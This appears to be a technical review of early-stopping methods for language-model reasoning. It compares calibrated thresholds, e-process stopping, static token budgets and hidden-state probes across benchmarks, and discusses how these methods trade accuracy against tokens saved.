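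Wang and colleagues repeated this with Qwen3-8B on 1,011 AIME problems, using 40 random samples of 50 calibration questions. The error on the remaining questions often exceeded the limit without the margin, but stayed below it with the margin. The signals included a hidden-state probe they had trained on AIME, which was the most efficient at every limit they tried. A probe can clearly beat signals from trial answers when its training, calibration and test questions all come from the same source.

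They then calibrated on AIME and tested on GPQA-Diamond, and did the reverse, and the error stayed below the limit both ways. When they calibrated on problems with short traces and tested on problems with long ones, the upper threshold still worked reasonably well, but the lower one led to too many errors. The lower threshold's formula would lead us to expect this, since the model may need more tokens on a longer problem before its confidence rises.

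The result for AIME and GPQA-Diamond is the most direct evidence that an error limit can hold when the subject changes. However, the safety margin may have covered much of the difference between the two benchmarks. Lee, Han and Kim, who compared their own method with this one, say the margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality. At 95% confidence and with 50 calibration questions, it would be about 17 percentage points. Even a threshold with no observed errors could then be certified only for limits of 17% or more, so the test can't show whether a 5% limit would also hold.

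### Stopping without calibration

Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, do away with calibration questions altogether. An e-process is a running measure of evidence, which one can think of as the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against a hypothesis at every step. After t paragraphs of reasoning, the gambler has

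E = (1 + λ₁φ₁)(1 + λ₂φ₂) … (1 + λₜφₜ),

where λ is the share of the money at stake, chosen before each bet, and φ is the outcome, between −1 and 1.

The method runs two such processes on one signal. In the first, φ is positive when the signal is above its own slow-moving average, and the model stops and answers once the gambler's money reaches 1/α, where the user chooses α. In the second, φ is 1 when the signal falls and −1 when it rises, and the model gives up once the gambler's money reaches the same threshold. With α at 0.05, the threshold is 20. The first bet is always zero and the stake is at most half the gambler's money, so the model gives up after nine falls in a row at the earliest, when the gambler has 1.5⁸, or about 25.6.

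Ville's inequality, a theorem from probability theory, guarantees that if the bets are not favourable on average, given everything seen so far, the chance that the gambler ever reaches 1/α is at most α. This holds however often the software checks, which avoids the problem of many cues in one trace.

The guarantee depends on an assumption about the signal rather than the calibration questions, and it covers a different kind of mistake, a false alarm, which here means stopping when the signal had no real tendency to rise. Stopping because the model has grown steadily more confident in a wrong answer doesn't count as a false alarm, and Hosseini and colleagues found that confidence tends to rise in traces that end wrongly. An α of 0.05 therefore doesn't mean that 5% of the answers are wrong. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the signal.

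Their best signal was how long the trial answer had stayed the same, so the model still has to produce a trial answer after every paragraph. They tested three models on four benchmarks, all in mathematics. With at most half of the usual tokens, and with the option to give up on questions, the method averaged 57.4% accuracy and the best version of Conformal Thinking averaged 44.1%. Without that option, the gap was small, at 56.7% against 54.5%. Full reasoning reached 72.6%.

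Lee and colleagues also applied Conformal Thinking thresholds set with Qwen3-8B on AIME to other models and other mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy for a given number of tokens dropped substantially. This is compatible with the more favourable result for AIME and GPQA-Diamond, which concerned only whether errors stayed within the limit, because a threshold can meet that limit on a new task and still use tokens inefficiently.

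### The static budget as a baseline

The length of a static budget is also a threshold, and Learn then Test can certify it in the same way. Dong and colleagues did this for budgets at intervals of 128 tokens up to 1,024 tokens, and at intervals of 256 after that. Across 15 combinations of model and benchmark, they compared the shortest certified budget with the certified version of their eight-feature classifier that used the fewest tokens. For each combination, they randomly split the questions in half 50 times, using one half for calibration and the other for testing.

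The table gives the average share of tokens saved at a 5% limit on lost-correct risk, first for the static budget and then for the learned rule.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 34.1 / 45.7 | 33.6 / 50.6 | 16.5 / 8.2 | 1.3 / 0.0 |
| MATH-500 | 13.7 / 25.2 | 18.3 / 28.7 | 22.9 / 18.8 | 21.2 / 14.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 31.1 / 26.0 | 33.4 / 19.2 | 24.2 / 19.8 | 30.2 / 23.9 |
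| AQuA | 18.7 / 29.1 | – | – | – |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4.0 / 11.0 | 4.7 / 19.2 | – | – |

The learned rule saved 22.7% on average and the static budget 20.5%, though the learned rule saved more in seven cases and the static budget in eight. If a paper compares its rule only with full reasoning, the savings it reports may therefore be ones that a static budget would also have achieved.

The static budget does well on MMLU-Pro because full reasoning gets many of those questions wrong. Stopping early on them can't count as losing a correct answer, and the budget cuts short every long trace among them. These questions supplied 12 to 20 percentage points of the budget's savings. By contrast, for one in ten of the questions that the Qwen3 models eventually got right on GPQA-Diamond, the trial answer wasn't reliably correct until 5,800 to 7,500 tokens into the trace. A single budget has to be long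 enough for these questions, while the learned rule can stop earlier on others.

Results at one error limit are a poor guide to results at another. In eight of the 15 cases, the better method changed at least once as the limit rose from 5% to 20%. Savings also rose steeply, to an average of about 57% for the static budget and 59% for the learned rule at the 20% limit. Which method does better also depends partly on chance. When the researchers sampled new traces from Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Pro, the learned rule did better in one of three runs.

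Neither method is best everywhere, so one can certify both and use whichever saves more. Splitting the permitted chance of error between them raises the minimum number of calibration questions from 59 to 72. This usually reduced the saving only slightly, but with Qwen3-32B on GPQA-Diamond the saving fell from 19.2% to 7.6%. With only 99 calibration questions, the stricter test allowed no losses, and the learned rule's best thresholds usually had one.

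### Moving thresholds between tasks

Certification worked on the task where it was calibrated, with an average lost-correct risk on the test halves of at most 3.4% for static budgets and 3.6% for learned rules.

Dong and colleagues then applied each budget and each learned rule, unchanged, to the other benchmarks they had run with the same model. This gave 44 pairs, each made up of a calibration task and a new task. The learned rule uses trial answers rather than hidden states, so the results apply to probes only by analogy.

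Static budgets and learned rules each exceeded the 5% target in 18 of the 44 pairs. Both did worst when calibrated on GSM8K and applied to MATH-500 with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, where the static budget lost the correct answer on 50.8% of all questions and the learned rule on 45.0%. The table shows the lost-correct risk in percent for Qwen3-8B, with the static budget first. The diagonal shows the risk on the calibration task itself.

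| Calibrated on | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro | AQuA | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.2 / 3.6 | 22.6 / 21.6 | 13.0 / 15.2 | 7.9 / 17.8 | 26.3 / 27.4 |
| MATH-500 | 0.0 / 0.3 | 2.5 / 2.9 | 1.2 / 1.7 | 0.1 / 0.7 | 4.0 / 4.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.5 / 1.5 | 6.0 / 8.2 | 3.1 / 3.1 | 2.8 / 1.6 | 9.8 / 5.3 |
| AQuA | 0.4 / 1.1 | 5.5 / 9.3 | 2.8 / 3.4 | 2.1 / 2.5 | 9.3 / 6.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.0 / 1.6 | 0.6 / 5.8 | 0.2 / 1.8 | 0.0 / 1.8 | 1.8 / 1.1 |

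Whether a threshold keeps its error rate on a new task depends more on the length of the reasoning than on the subject. Thresholds set on MATH-500 stayed within the target error rate on graduate science, while thresholds set on GSM8K failed badly on MATH-500, although both are mathematics. In the 22 pairs where the calibration task had the shorter average trace, static budgets exceeded the target in 17 and learned rules in 16. When the calibration task had the longer average trace, static budgets exceeded it in only one pair and learned rules in only two.

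A static token budget that works on one task can fail on another because the model takes longer to settle on correct answers in some tasks. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B has a settled, correct trial answer by 768 tokens for 90% of the questions it eventually gets right. On MATH-500, reaching the same percentage takes 3,336 tokens. A budget that is safe on GSM8K therefore ends many MATH-500 traces before the model has settled on the correct answer.

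Learned rules failed as often as static budgets, 18 times each, even though they respond to each question. The equal counts slightly overstate how well the learned rules did. With R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the rule calibrated on GSM8K never stopped the model early, so it could not fail on the two other benchmarks, whereas the static budget failed on both. Without these two pairs, learned rules failed 18 times and static budgets 16.

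A threshold calibrated on a task with long traces is safe to use on a task with short ones, but it saves fewer tokens than it could. In those task pairs, static budgets saved 6.7% of tokens on average, compared with 24.3% when calibrated on the new task, and learned rules saved 14.8%, compared with 28.0%. An operator who wants one threshold for every task could calibrate it on the hardest problems and accept smaller savings.

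The same pattern may explain why the certified probes gave mixed results. Wu and colleagues set their thresholds on deliberately difficult questions, and on other benchmarks the error limit generally held but the savings shrank. *LYNX* set its threshold on MATH and lost the most accuracy on AMC and AIME, where QwQ-32B's traces were about 1.7 and 2.4 times as long as on MATH-500. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of trace length, because harder benchmarks differ in other ways too. LYNX still lost 1.5 points at its 95% setting on GSM8K, where traces are short.

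### What recalibration restores

When Dong and colleagues repeated the certification on questions from the new task, the average risk fell below 5% in all 44 pairs. For the learned rule, this meant choosing a new threshold while keeping the old classifier. The classifier's scores were still useful on the new task, and only the threshold had been wrong. With the Qwen3 models, the old classifier with its new threshold saved 23.1% of tokens on average, compared with 21.1% for a recalibrated static budget. Retraining the classifier as well raised the saving to 28.2%.

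With the two R1-Distill models, the old classifier saved 8.2% and the retrained one saved 14.3%, both less than the static budget's 19.4%. Setting a new threshold restores the error limit on any task, but it can't make stopping efficient when the classifier's signal is weak.

Recalibration also takes more than the minimum of 59 questions to reach its full savings. With 25 or 50 questions from the new task, no threshold passed, so the model had to reason in full. With 100 questions, static budgets saved 13.9% and learned rules saved 14.5%. With 200, static budgets saved 19.1% and learned rules 17.9%, both still less than with the full calibration halves.

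Noticing that recalibration is necessary may be harder than doing it. An operator can't tell from the answers users receive which ones full reasoning would have corrected, and token savings can rise along with the error rate. The static budget that lost 22.6% of questions on MATH-500 cut tokens by 70.9%, compared with 13.7% for a budget calibrated there. To measure the risk, an operator has to let the model finish reasoning on a sample of questions with known answers. Changes in real traffic are likely to be smaller than a move from one benchmark to another, so failures as large as those in the table should be rare in practice.

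### The missing test for probes

Dong and colleagues also certified a rule based on hidden states, using Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro. At each checkpoint, a linear probe uses the last token's hidden state to predict whether stopping is safe. The model gives a trial answer only when the rule stops it.

| Benchmark | Probe's AUC | Lost-correct risk | Saving, probe | Saving, static budget | Saving, learned rule |
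|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.69 | 2.2% | 14.1% | 13.7% | 25.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.73 | 3.3% | 18.9% | 31.1% | 26.0% |

The probe's rule stayed within the 5% limit on both benchmarks, but it saved about as much as a static budget on MATH-500 and much less on MMLU-Pro. Reading a different layer or adding the token count changed little. The probe gained an advantage over the learned rule when the researchers counted each reprocessed token as a quarter of a token. The learned rule then saved nothing because of its repeated trial answers, while the probe still saved 9.5% on MATH-500 and 14.7% on MMLU-Pro. The static budget saved 7.1% and 22.5%, respectively.

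Dong and colleagues caution that they tested one linear classifier on one model and two tasks, and that a stronger method of reading hidden states may do better. There is some reason to expect this, because their probe reads a single token at fixed positions, regardless of where the model is in its reasoning, while TERMINATOR and Goodfire's probes worked much better when they combined many tokens. Dong and colleagues calibrated their probe separately on each benchmark and did not include it in the 44 transfers, so its risk on an unfamiliar task is unknown.

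## Testing stopping signals against correct answers

Papers on stopping rules usually report that accuracy stayed about the same while the model used fewer tokens. An unchanged score can mean that gains and losses cancelled out, or that the benchmark was too small to reveal a loss. The token count can also leave out reasoning that the model does after the rule ends its thinking phase.

### What a small benchmark can show

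With SpecExit, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on AIME rose from 86.7% to 90.0%. On 30 problems, that is 27 correct answers instead of 26. On GPQA-Diamond, its accuracy stayed at 68.7%, or 136 of 198 questions. The standard error of a score p on n questions is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

which is 3.3 percentage points for GPQA-Diamond and 6.2 for AIME.

Comparing the methods on the same questions is more precise than this, because questions with the same result under both methods cancel out. If a rule makes b correct answers wrong and c wrong answers correct, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about √(b + c)/n, where n is the number of questions. If a rule changes ten answers in each direction on GPQA-Diamond, measured accuracy stays the same, but the standard error is 2.3 points, so the rule could still lower true accuracy by about four points.

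AIME, GPQA-Diamond, MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench together have fewer than 1,800 questions, too few to reliably detect a true accuracy loss of one percentage point. If stopping early changes whether the answer is correct on 10% of questions, it takes about 3,800 questions to reduce the 95% margin of error to one point.

### Reasoning that continues after the exit

In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied what models write after a forced exit. They ran DEER and Dynasor on four models and five benchmarks and looked for responses with a second end-of-thinking marker, as if the model had still been reasoning. The second marker never appeared when the model had ended its reasoning by itself.

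The table shows the averages for DEER. The last column counts the trace and the response together.

| Model | Responses with a second marker | Trace tokens saved | All tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 2.2% | 26% | 19% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 32% | 26% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 16.3% | 22% | 4% |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 44% | 9% |

With QwQ-32B, DEER shortened the average reasoning trace by 2,161 tokens but lengthened the average response after it by 1,646, for a net saving of 515 tokens. Counting only the trace would overstate the saving about fourfold.

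The text before the second marker looks like ordinary reasoning. When R1-Distill-Qwen-14B carried on after DEER stopped it on AIME, it typically wrote another 4,674 tokens before the second marker, including 22 instances of "Wait". Across benchmarks, this text tended to be longer when DEER had cut more reasoning (correlation 0.67). On MATH-500, a second marker was rare when DEER had cut less than a fifth of the trace, but appeared in about 40% of cases when it had cut more than nine tenths.

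To find out why, Koh and colleagues changed how much attention the model paid to the inserted marker. They added a constant α to the score that the model converts into the marker's attention weight. Setting α = 4 multiplies the marker's weight relative to every other token by e⁴, or about 55. In R1-Distill-Qwen-14B with DEER, the share of responses with a second marker fell from 16.3% to 3.8%, and responses became 47% shorter. The same change to the token just before the marker made the problem worse. Weak attention to the marker is therefore part of the cause, at least in this model. The change had less effect on QwQ-32B, which also wrote a second marker in 60% of responses when it had to skip reasoning. This suggests that the habit comes from training.

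The extra reasoning also helps the model get answers right. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B originally wrote a second marker on 178 questions and answered 155 of them correctly. With stronger attention to the marker, it answered 135 of them correctly. Part of DEER's accuracy on these questions therefore seems to come from reasoning done after DEER had supposedly ended it. On the other questions, the stronger attention mostly raised accuracy, so average accuracy over the five benchmarks still rose slightly.

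Training labels based on forced exits can mark unfinished reasoning as finished, because the model may work out the rest in its response. A probe trained on such labels learns to stop too soon. The model may still answer correctly if it has room to finish, and the main drawback is then a longer response. If a limit on response length cuts it off, it doesn't reach the answer. Trial answers limited to a few tokens avoid the problem because they leave no room for more reasoning.

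### Ten rules on the same traces

The broadest independent test of stopping rules is the November 2026 comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, which covers ten methods, five models and eight benchmarks. Each model first answered every question with full reasoning, in traces of up to 32,768 tokens. The researchers then ran every method on these saved traces. When a method triggered a stop, they inserted the end-of-thinking marker at that point and had the model write a new response of up to 2,048 tokens.

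All methods used the same traces, so none had an easier set, though random sampling still affected the new responses. The compute counted for each method included the trace up to the exit, the response and any trial answers, but not the time needed to manage the model's cache.

TERMINATOR and Thought Calibration (Wu and colleagues' certified linear probes) are the two methods of the ten that read hidden states. Nguyen and colleagues retrained both methods on MATH and old AIME problems. They didn't run SpecExit or LYNX, so the comparison is no evidence for or against either.

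### The TITE score

Nguyen and colleagues introduced a score called Target-Integrated Token Efficiency (TITE), which combines accuracy and token use. It compares each method with an oracle that tries 12 reasoning budgets, from 512 to 32,768 tokens, and uses the answer key to pick the smallest budget that gives a correct answer.

Suppose a model answers four of ten questions correctly without reasoning, and the oracle answers eight correctly. TITE measures how much reasoning a method uses for each additional correct answer. It sorts the questions the method answers correctly by the amount of reasoning used, then takes the amounts for the fifth through eighth.

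| Correct answers required | Oracle's cost | Method's cost | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 1,000 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 800 | 2,000 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 2,000 | Never reached | 0 |

The efficiency at each accuracy target is the compute the oracle uses divided by the compute the method uses, capped at 1. TITE is the average of these efficiencies, which is 0.29 in this example. The full calculation uses 1,000 evenly spaced accuracy targets.

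TITE is hard to compare across subjects because stopping rules often can't match the oracle's accuracy. With R1-Qwen3-8B on the two factuality benchmarks, TruthfulQA and HaluEval, accuracy is 49.4% without reasoning, 54.0% with full reasoning and 73.0% for the oracle. Full reasoning therefore achieves only about a fifth of the oracle's gain over no reasoning, and a rule that matched full reasoning's accuracy could score no more than about 0.20, however early it stopped. In mathematics and science, the same calculation gives a limit of about 0.85. Some of the oracle's lead is also luck, since it has 12 chances to be right, and on HaluEval each one is a choice between yes and no.

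### Results by subject

The table shows accuracy in percent. "Mathematics and science" combines AIME 2026, MATH-500, GSM8K, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, and "Code" is LiveCodeBench. DEER, which relies on trial answers, is included for comparison.

| Subject | Model | No reasoning | Full reasoning | TERMINATOR | Thought Calibration | DEER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science | Gemma 4 E4B | 29.7 | 60.4 | 30.2 | 49.3 | 57.3 |
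| Mathematics and science | gpt-oss-20b | 38.1 | 82.4 | 45.0 | 66.1 | 77.3 |
| Mathematics and science | Qwen3.5-4B | 46.9 | 80.2 | 57.2 | 30.8 | 68.6 |
| Mathematics and science | Qwen3.5-9B | 51.3 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 51.9 | 74.0 |
| Mathematics and science | R1-Qwen3-8B | 26.9 | 76.6 | 28.6 | 55.3 | 72.7 |
| Code | Gemma 4 E4B | 27.8 | 41.5 | 33.1 | 38.7 | 41.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-20b | 38.5 | 51.0 | 41.0 | 45.8 | 52.8 |
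| Code | Qwen3.5-4B | 25.4 | 42.4 | 37.4 | 32.3 | 37.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-9B | 35.6 | 53.0 | 45.0 | 38.8 | 44.5 |
| Code | R1-Qwen3-8B | 19.1 | 38.2 | 21.1 | 29.5 | 36.5 |
| Factuality | Gemma 4 E4B | 52.5 | 55.9 | 45.8 | 56.0 | 55.9 |
| Factuality | gpt-oss-20b | 53.6 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 60.2 | 59.4 |
| Factuality | Qwen3.5-4B | 52.4 | 56.9 | 53.1 | 49.2 | 46.5 |
| Factuality | Qwen3.5-9B | 58.7 | 63.5 | 43.1 | 42.3 | 58.1 |
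| Factuality | R1-Qwen3-8B | 49.4 | 54.0 | 33.5 | 53.8 | 56.5 |

Both hidden-state methods did badly in mathematics and science. With R1-Qwen3-8B, TERMINATOR scored 28.6% and Thought Calibration 55.3%, compared with 76.6% for full reasoning. DEER was more accurate than both methods with all five models.

The token savings didn't make up for this. TERMINATOR, as retrained here, had a TITE between 0.02 and 0.09 in mathematics and science, depending on the model, while DEER's was between 0.19 and 0.38. Statistical Early Exit, a rule based on the model's uncertainty, saved few tokens and usually stayed close to the accuracy of full reasoning, but it still scored higher than TERMINATOR, with a TITE of at least 0.15 for every model.

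The highest TITE scores in mathematics and science ranged from 0.21 to 0.41. DEER scored highest with gpt-oss-20b, and EntroCut, which uses the entropy of the model's next tokens, scored highest with Qwen3.5-9B and R1-Qwen3-8B. With the other two models, a rule combining DEER and EntroCut scored highest, but the researchers had chosen its settings based on their TITE scores on the benchmarks.

Thought Calibration did better outside mathematics and science. On code with Gemma 4 E4B, its TITE of 0.468 was the highest in the comparison, with accuracy 2.8 points below full reasoning. It also had the best TITE on factuality with gpt-oss-20b. But with the two Qwen3.5 models, its factuality accuracy was lower than with no reasoning at all, and no method had a useful TITE. Reasoning adds only about five points of accuracy in these cases, so a stopping rule has little gain to preserve.

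### Why TERMINATOR failed the retest

In Nagle and colleagues' own tests, Qwen3-8B averaged 77.9% with TERMINATOR and 79.6% with full reasoning. In the retest, R1-Qwen3-8B did barely better with TERMINATOR than with no reasoning. The most obvious difference is that Nagle and colleagues used training data from mathematics, code and science, while the retest used only mathematics.

That can't be the main reason, because accuracy fell sharply in mathematics too. R1-Qwen3-8B's 28.6% is an average over five benchmarks, three of them in mathematics. If the benchmarks count equally, its mathematics average is at most 48%, even if it scored zero on the other two. With full reasoning, the mathematics average is at least 61%, even if the model scored 100% on the other two. Nagle and colleagues had also trained a classifier on MATH alone, and it reached 91% on MATH-500.

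With Qwen3.5-4B, reasoning adds 17.0 points on code, and TERMINATOR kept 12.0 of them, or 71%, compared with 31% of the gain in mathematics and science. It kept a larger share on code with all five models, although code was the unfamiliar subject. This fits the earlier finding that TERMINATOR often stops later on unfamiliar material.

Differences in the labels are a more likely cause. Nagle and colleagues had a second model find where the text first derives the final answer. Nguyen and colleagues instead labelled each trace by its "nearest valid exit position", apparently a point where a forced exit gives an acceptable answer. Models can answer many MATH problems with little or no reasoning, so this method would label many traces as sufficient almost from the start. If the model kept reasoning after the forced exit, the labels would move earlier still. The score of a classifier trained on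 such labels could easily pass 0.7, the threshold the retest kept, within the first few tokens.

Continued reasoning can't account for all of the lost accuracy. In the retest, gpt-oss-20b almost never showed signs of reasoning after a forced exit, but TERMINATOR still lowered its accuracy from 82.4% to 45.0%.

The 2,048-token limit on responses probably made the results worse. When Nagle and colleagues made Qwen3-8B skip its reasoning trace on AIME 2025, its output averaged 2,355 tokens. A model that TERMINATOR stops almost immediately would often need more tokens than the limit allows. The limit most affects the rules that stop earliest, and it could also help explain why some factuality scores were lower than those with no reasoning.

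Neither group trained the same classifier on both kinds of label, so the cause is uncertain. The retest shows that TERMINATOR's results depend heavily on how it is trained. The retest isn't good evidence that hidden states lack the signal, because no one adjusted the threshold for the new classifiers.

### A second retest of Thought Calibration

Nagle and colleagues also retrained Thought Calibration on s1K, the collection of mathematics and science questions that Wu and colleagues used. For each probe, they chose a tolerance, the maximum risk allowed on the calibration data. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2025 and, in brackets, the average share of the trace that remained.

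| Model | Full reasoning | Probe for "correct now" | Tolerance | Probe for "same as full reasoning" | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 74.4% | 65.8% (82%) | 25% | 43.1% (55%) | 25% |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.9% | 63.3% (71%) | 25% | 41.7% (46%) | 25% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 95.6% | 83.7% (91%) | 10% | 23.3% (61%) | 2.5% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 88.1% | 59.4% (80%) | 10% | 9.4% (34%) | 2.5% |

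The Ministral models lost more than 70 points of accuracy at a tolerance of 2.5%. The tolerance does not limit the loss of accuracy itself, but a user who took it as a rough guide to how many correct answers would be lost would be badly misled. Wu and colleagues had found that the probe for "same as full reasoning" generalised better, but here it did much worse. The retest by Nguyen and colleagues also found large losses at a tolerance of 5%.

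The results on code are too inconsistent to use. For the "correct now" probe with Qwen3-8B on HumanEval, one table gives an accuracy of 93.9% and another 71.8%, though both report the same share of the trace remaining. With Ministral-3-14B, the other probe kept 96% of the average trace but scored 9.6%, compared with 97.5% for full reasoning. Cutting so little reasoning is unlikely to cause such a drop, so the scoring may have been faulty.

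### When further reasoning loses the answer

Most of the methods that Nguyen and colleagues tested, including both hidden-state methods, failed most often by stopping too early. But a rule can also stop too late, after the model has abandoned a correct answer. To measure this, they took each correct answer from one method and checked the answers that other methods gave from later points in the same trace. The table shows the average share of later answers that were wrong.

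| Benchmark | Lowest of five models | Highest of five models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 1.6% | 5.2% |
| GSM8K | 1.4% | 7.8% |
| AIME 2026 | 0.8% | 9.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 6.0% | 13.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 10.1% | 16.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | 8.3% | 17.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 6.0% | 19.5% |
| HaluEval | 3.1% | 20.6% |

Correct answers were most stable in mathematics. The highest rate of correct answers becoming wrong, 20.59%, was for R1-Qwen3-8B on HaluEval, where a guess has an even chance of being right. If a model guesses correctly and then guesses again, the new guess will be wrong half the time, even though the extra reasoning did no harm.

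Nguyen and colleagues therefore ran a second test on a sample of questions from five benchmarks. They picked random points in each trace, sampled eight answers at each, and averaged the drop in accuracy from the earlier to the later point across all pairs, counting rises as zero. For example, if 4, 7 and 5 answers are correct at three successive points, accuracy falls by 25 percentage points between the second and third but doesn't fall between the other two pairs, so the average drop is 8.3 points. Some drops happen by chance, so the researchers estimated how large the average drop would be if accuracy never truly fell as reasoning continued, and subtracted that amount.

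The average remaining drop was 1.2 percentage points, and the largest was 3.6, for gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA. Further reasoning does sometimes turn right answers into wrong ones, but the average effect is small. The effect could still be large for a few questions, since the average includes many that the model always gets right or always gets wrong.

Caldarella and colleagues report much larger losses. They asked for an answer after every step of a trace and counted overthinking as harmful if any earlier answer was correct but the final one was wrong. The first three columns of numbers show accuracy.

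| Benchmark | Model | No reasoning | Full reasoning | Stopping at the first correct answer | Harmful overthinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Qwen3 | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| GPQA | InternS1 | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| AIME 2025 | InternS1 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

These losses reflect chance as well as bad reasoning. If a model had a 50% chance of being right at every step, almost every trace would contain a correct answer, and half would end with a wrong one. The rate of harmful overthinking would be about 50%, even though the model never got worse. On GPQA, with four options and more than 100 steps per trace, chance could contribute a lot. It should matter less on AIME, where answers are whole numbers up to 999, but those results may come from very few questions. The AIME percentages are all multiples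 of 1/12 for Qwen3 and of 1/18 for InternS1, which suggests samples of 12 and 18 questions.

Caldarella and colleagues also conclude that early stopping doesn't reduce harmful overthinking. In models that reason about images, stopping after five matching answers shortened traces by almost half, but the harmful rate rose from 10.1% to 18.4% and accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. These numbers can't all describe the same traces. Accuracy plus the harmful rate gives the share of questions with a correct answer at any point in the trace, and this share rose from 76.6% to 82.7%, even though shortening a trace can't add correct answers.

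The final answer also doesn't show how a model got there. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) tracks a model's probabilities for each possible answer during reasoning and reports that traces with the same endpoint and similar uncertainty can follow quite different paths.

In some traces, the stated conclusion stays the same even though the answers after forced exits change. Nguyen and colleagues examined 14 traces in which forced exits had produced a correct answer and then permanently stopped doing so. The model visibly moved away from its earlier answer in only four. It kept the same answer in the text in seven, and the other three were unclear.

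One clear case is a TruthfulQA question on which gpt-oss-20b first marked options A and B as correct. It then generated a possible exception for trade secrets and dropped A, leaving only B, and its accuracy didn't recover. A rule that stopped the reasoning earlier could have avoided this loss. Where the written conclusion never changes, the error may come from forcing the model to stop and answer, and a label based on a single answer at that point is unreliable.

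### Correct answers with little reasoning behind them

A stopping rule can also keep the correct answer but cut the reasoning that supports it. Nguyen and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, score how well the remaining trace justified the answer, from 10 to 100. They tested four rules on four models and four benchmarks, using up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers in each case.

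Among correct answers, the average score was lower than with full reasoning in 63 of 64 comparisons. For DEER, the drop ranged from 3.6 to 27.0 points. TERMINATOR's results varied far more. It scored 25.3 with gpt-oss-20b on GPQA-Diamond, where full reasoning scored 85.2, and 17.8 with Qwen3.5-4B on TruthfulQA, where full reasoning scored 90.8. All of these benchmarks except LiveCodeBench are multiple-choice, so some correct answers may be guesses.

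Full reasoning doesn't guarantee a good justification either. When full-reasoning traces scored below 50, the most common problem was that the reasoning contradicted the final answer, which happened in 49% of cases. For TERMINATOR, incomplete derivations caused 72% of the low scores, as one would expect from a rule that stops too early.

Part of the drop may come from cutting checks that the answer didn't need. The comparison also covers different sets of correct answers, because a model that stops early gets different questions right. The judge can assess only the written reasoning, so a model with a low score may still have worked out the answer internally.
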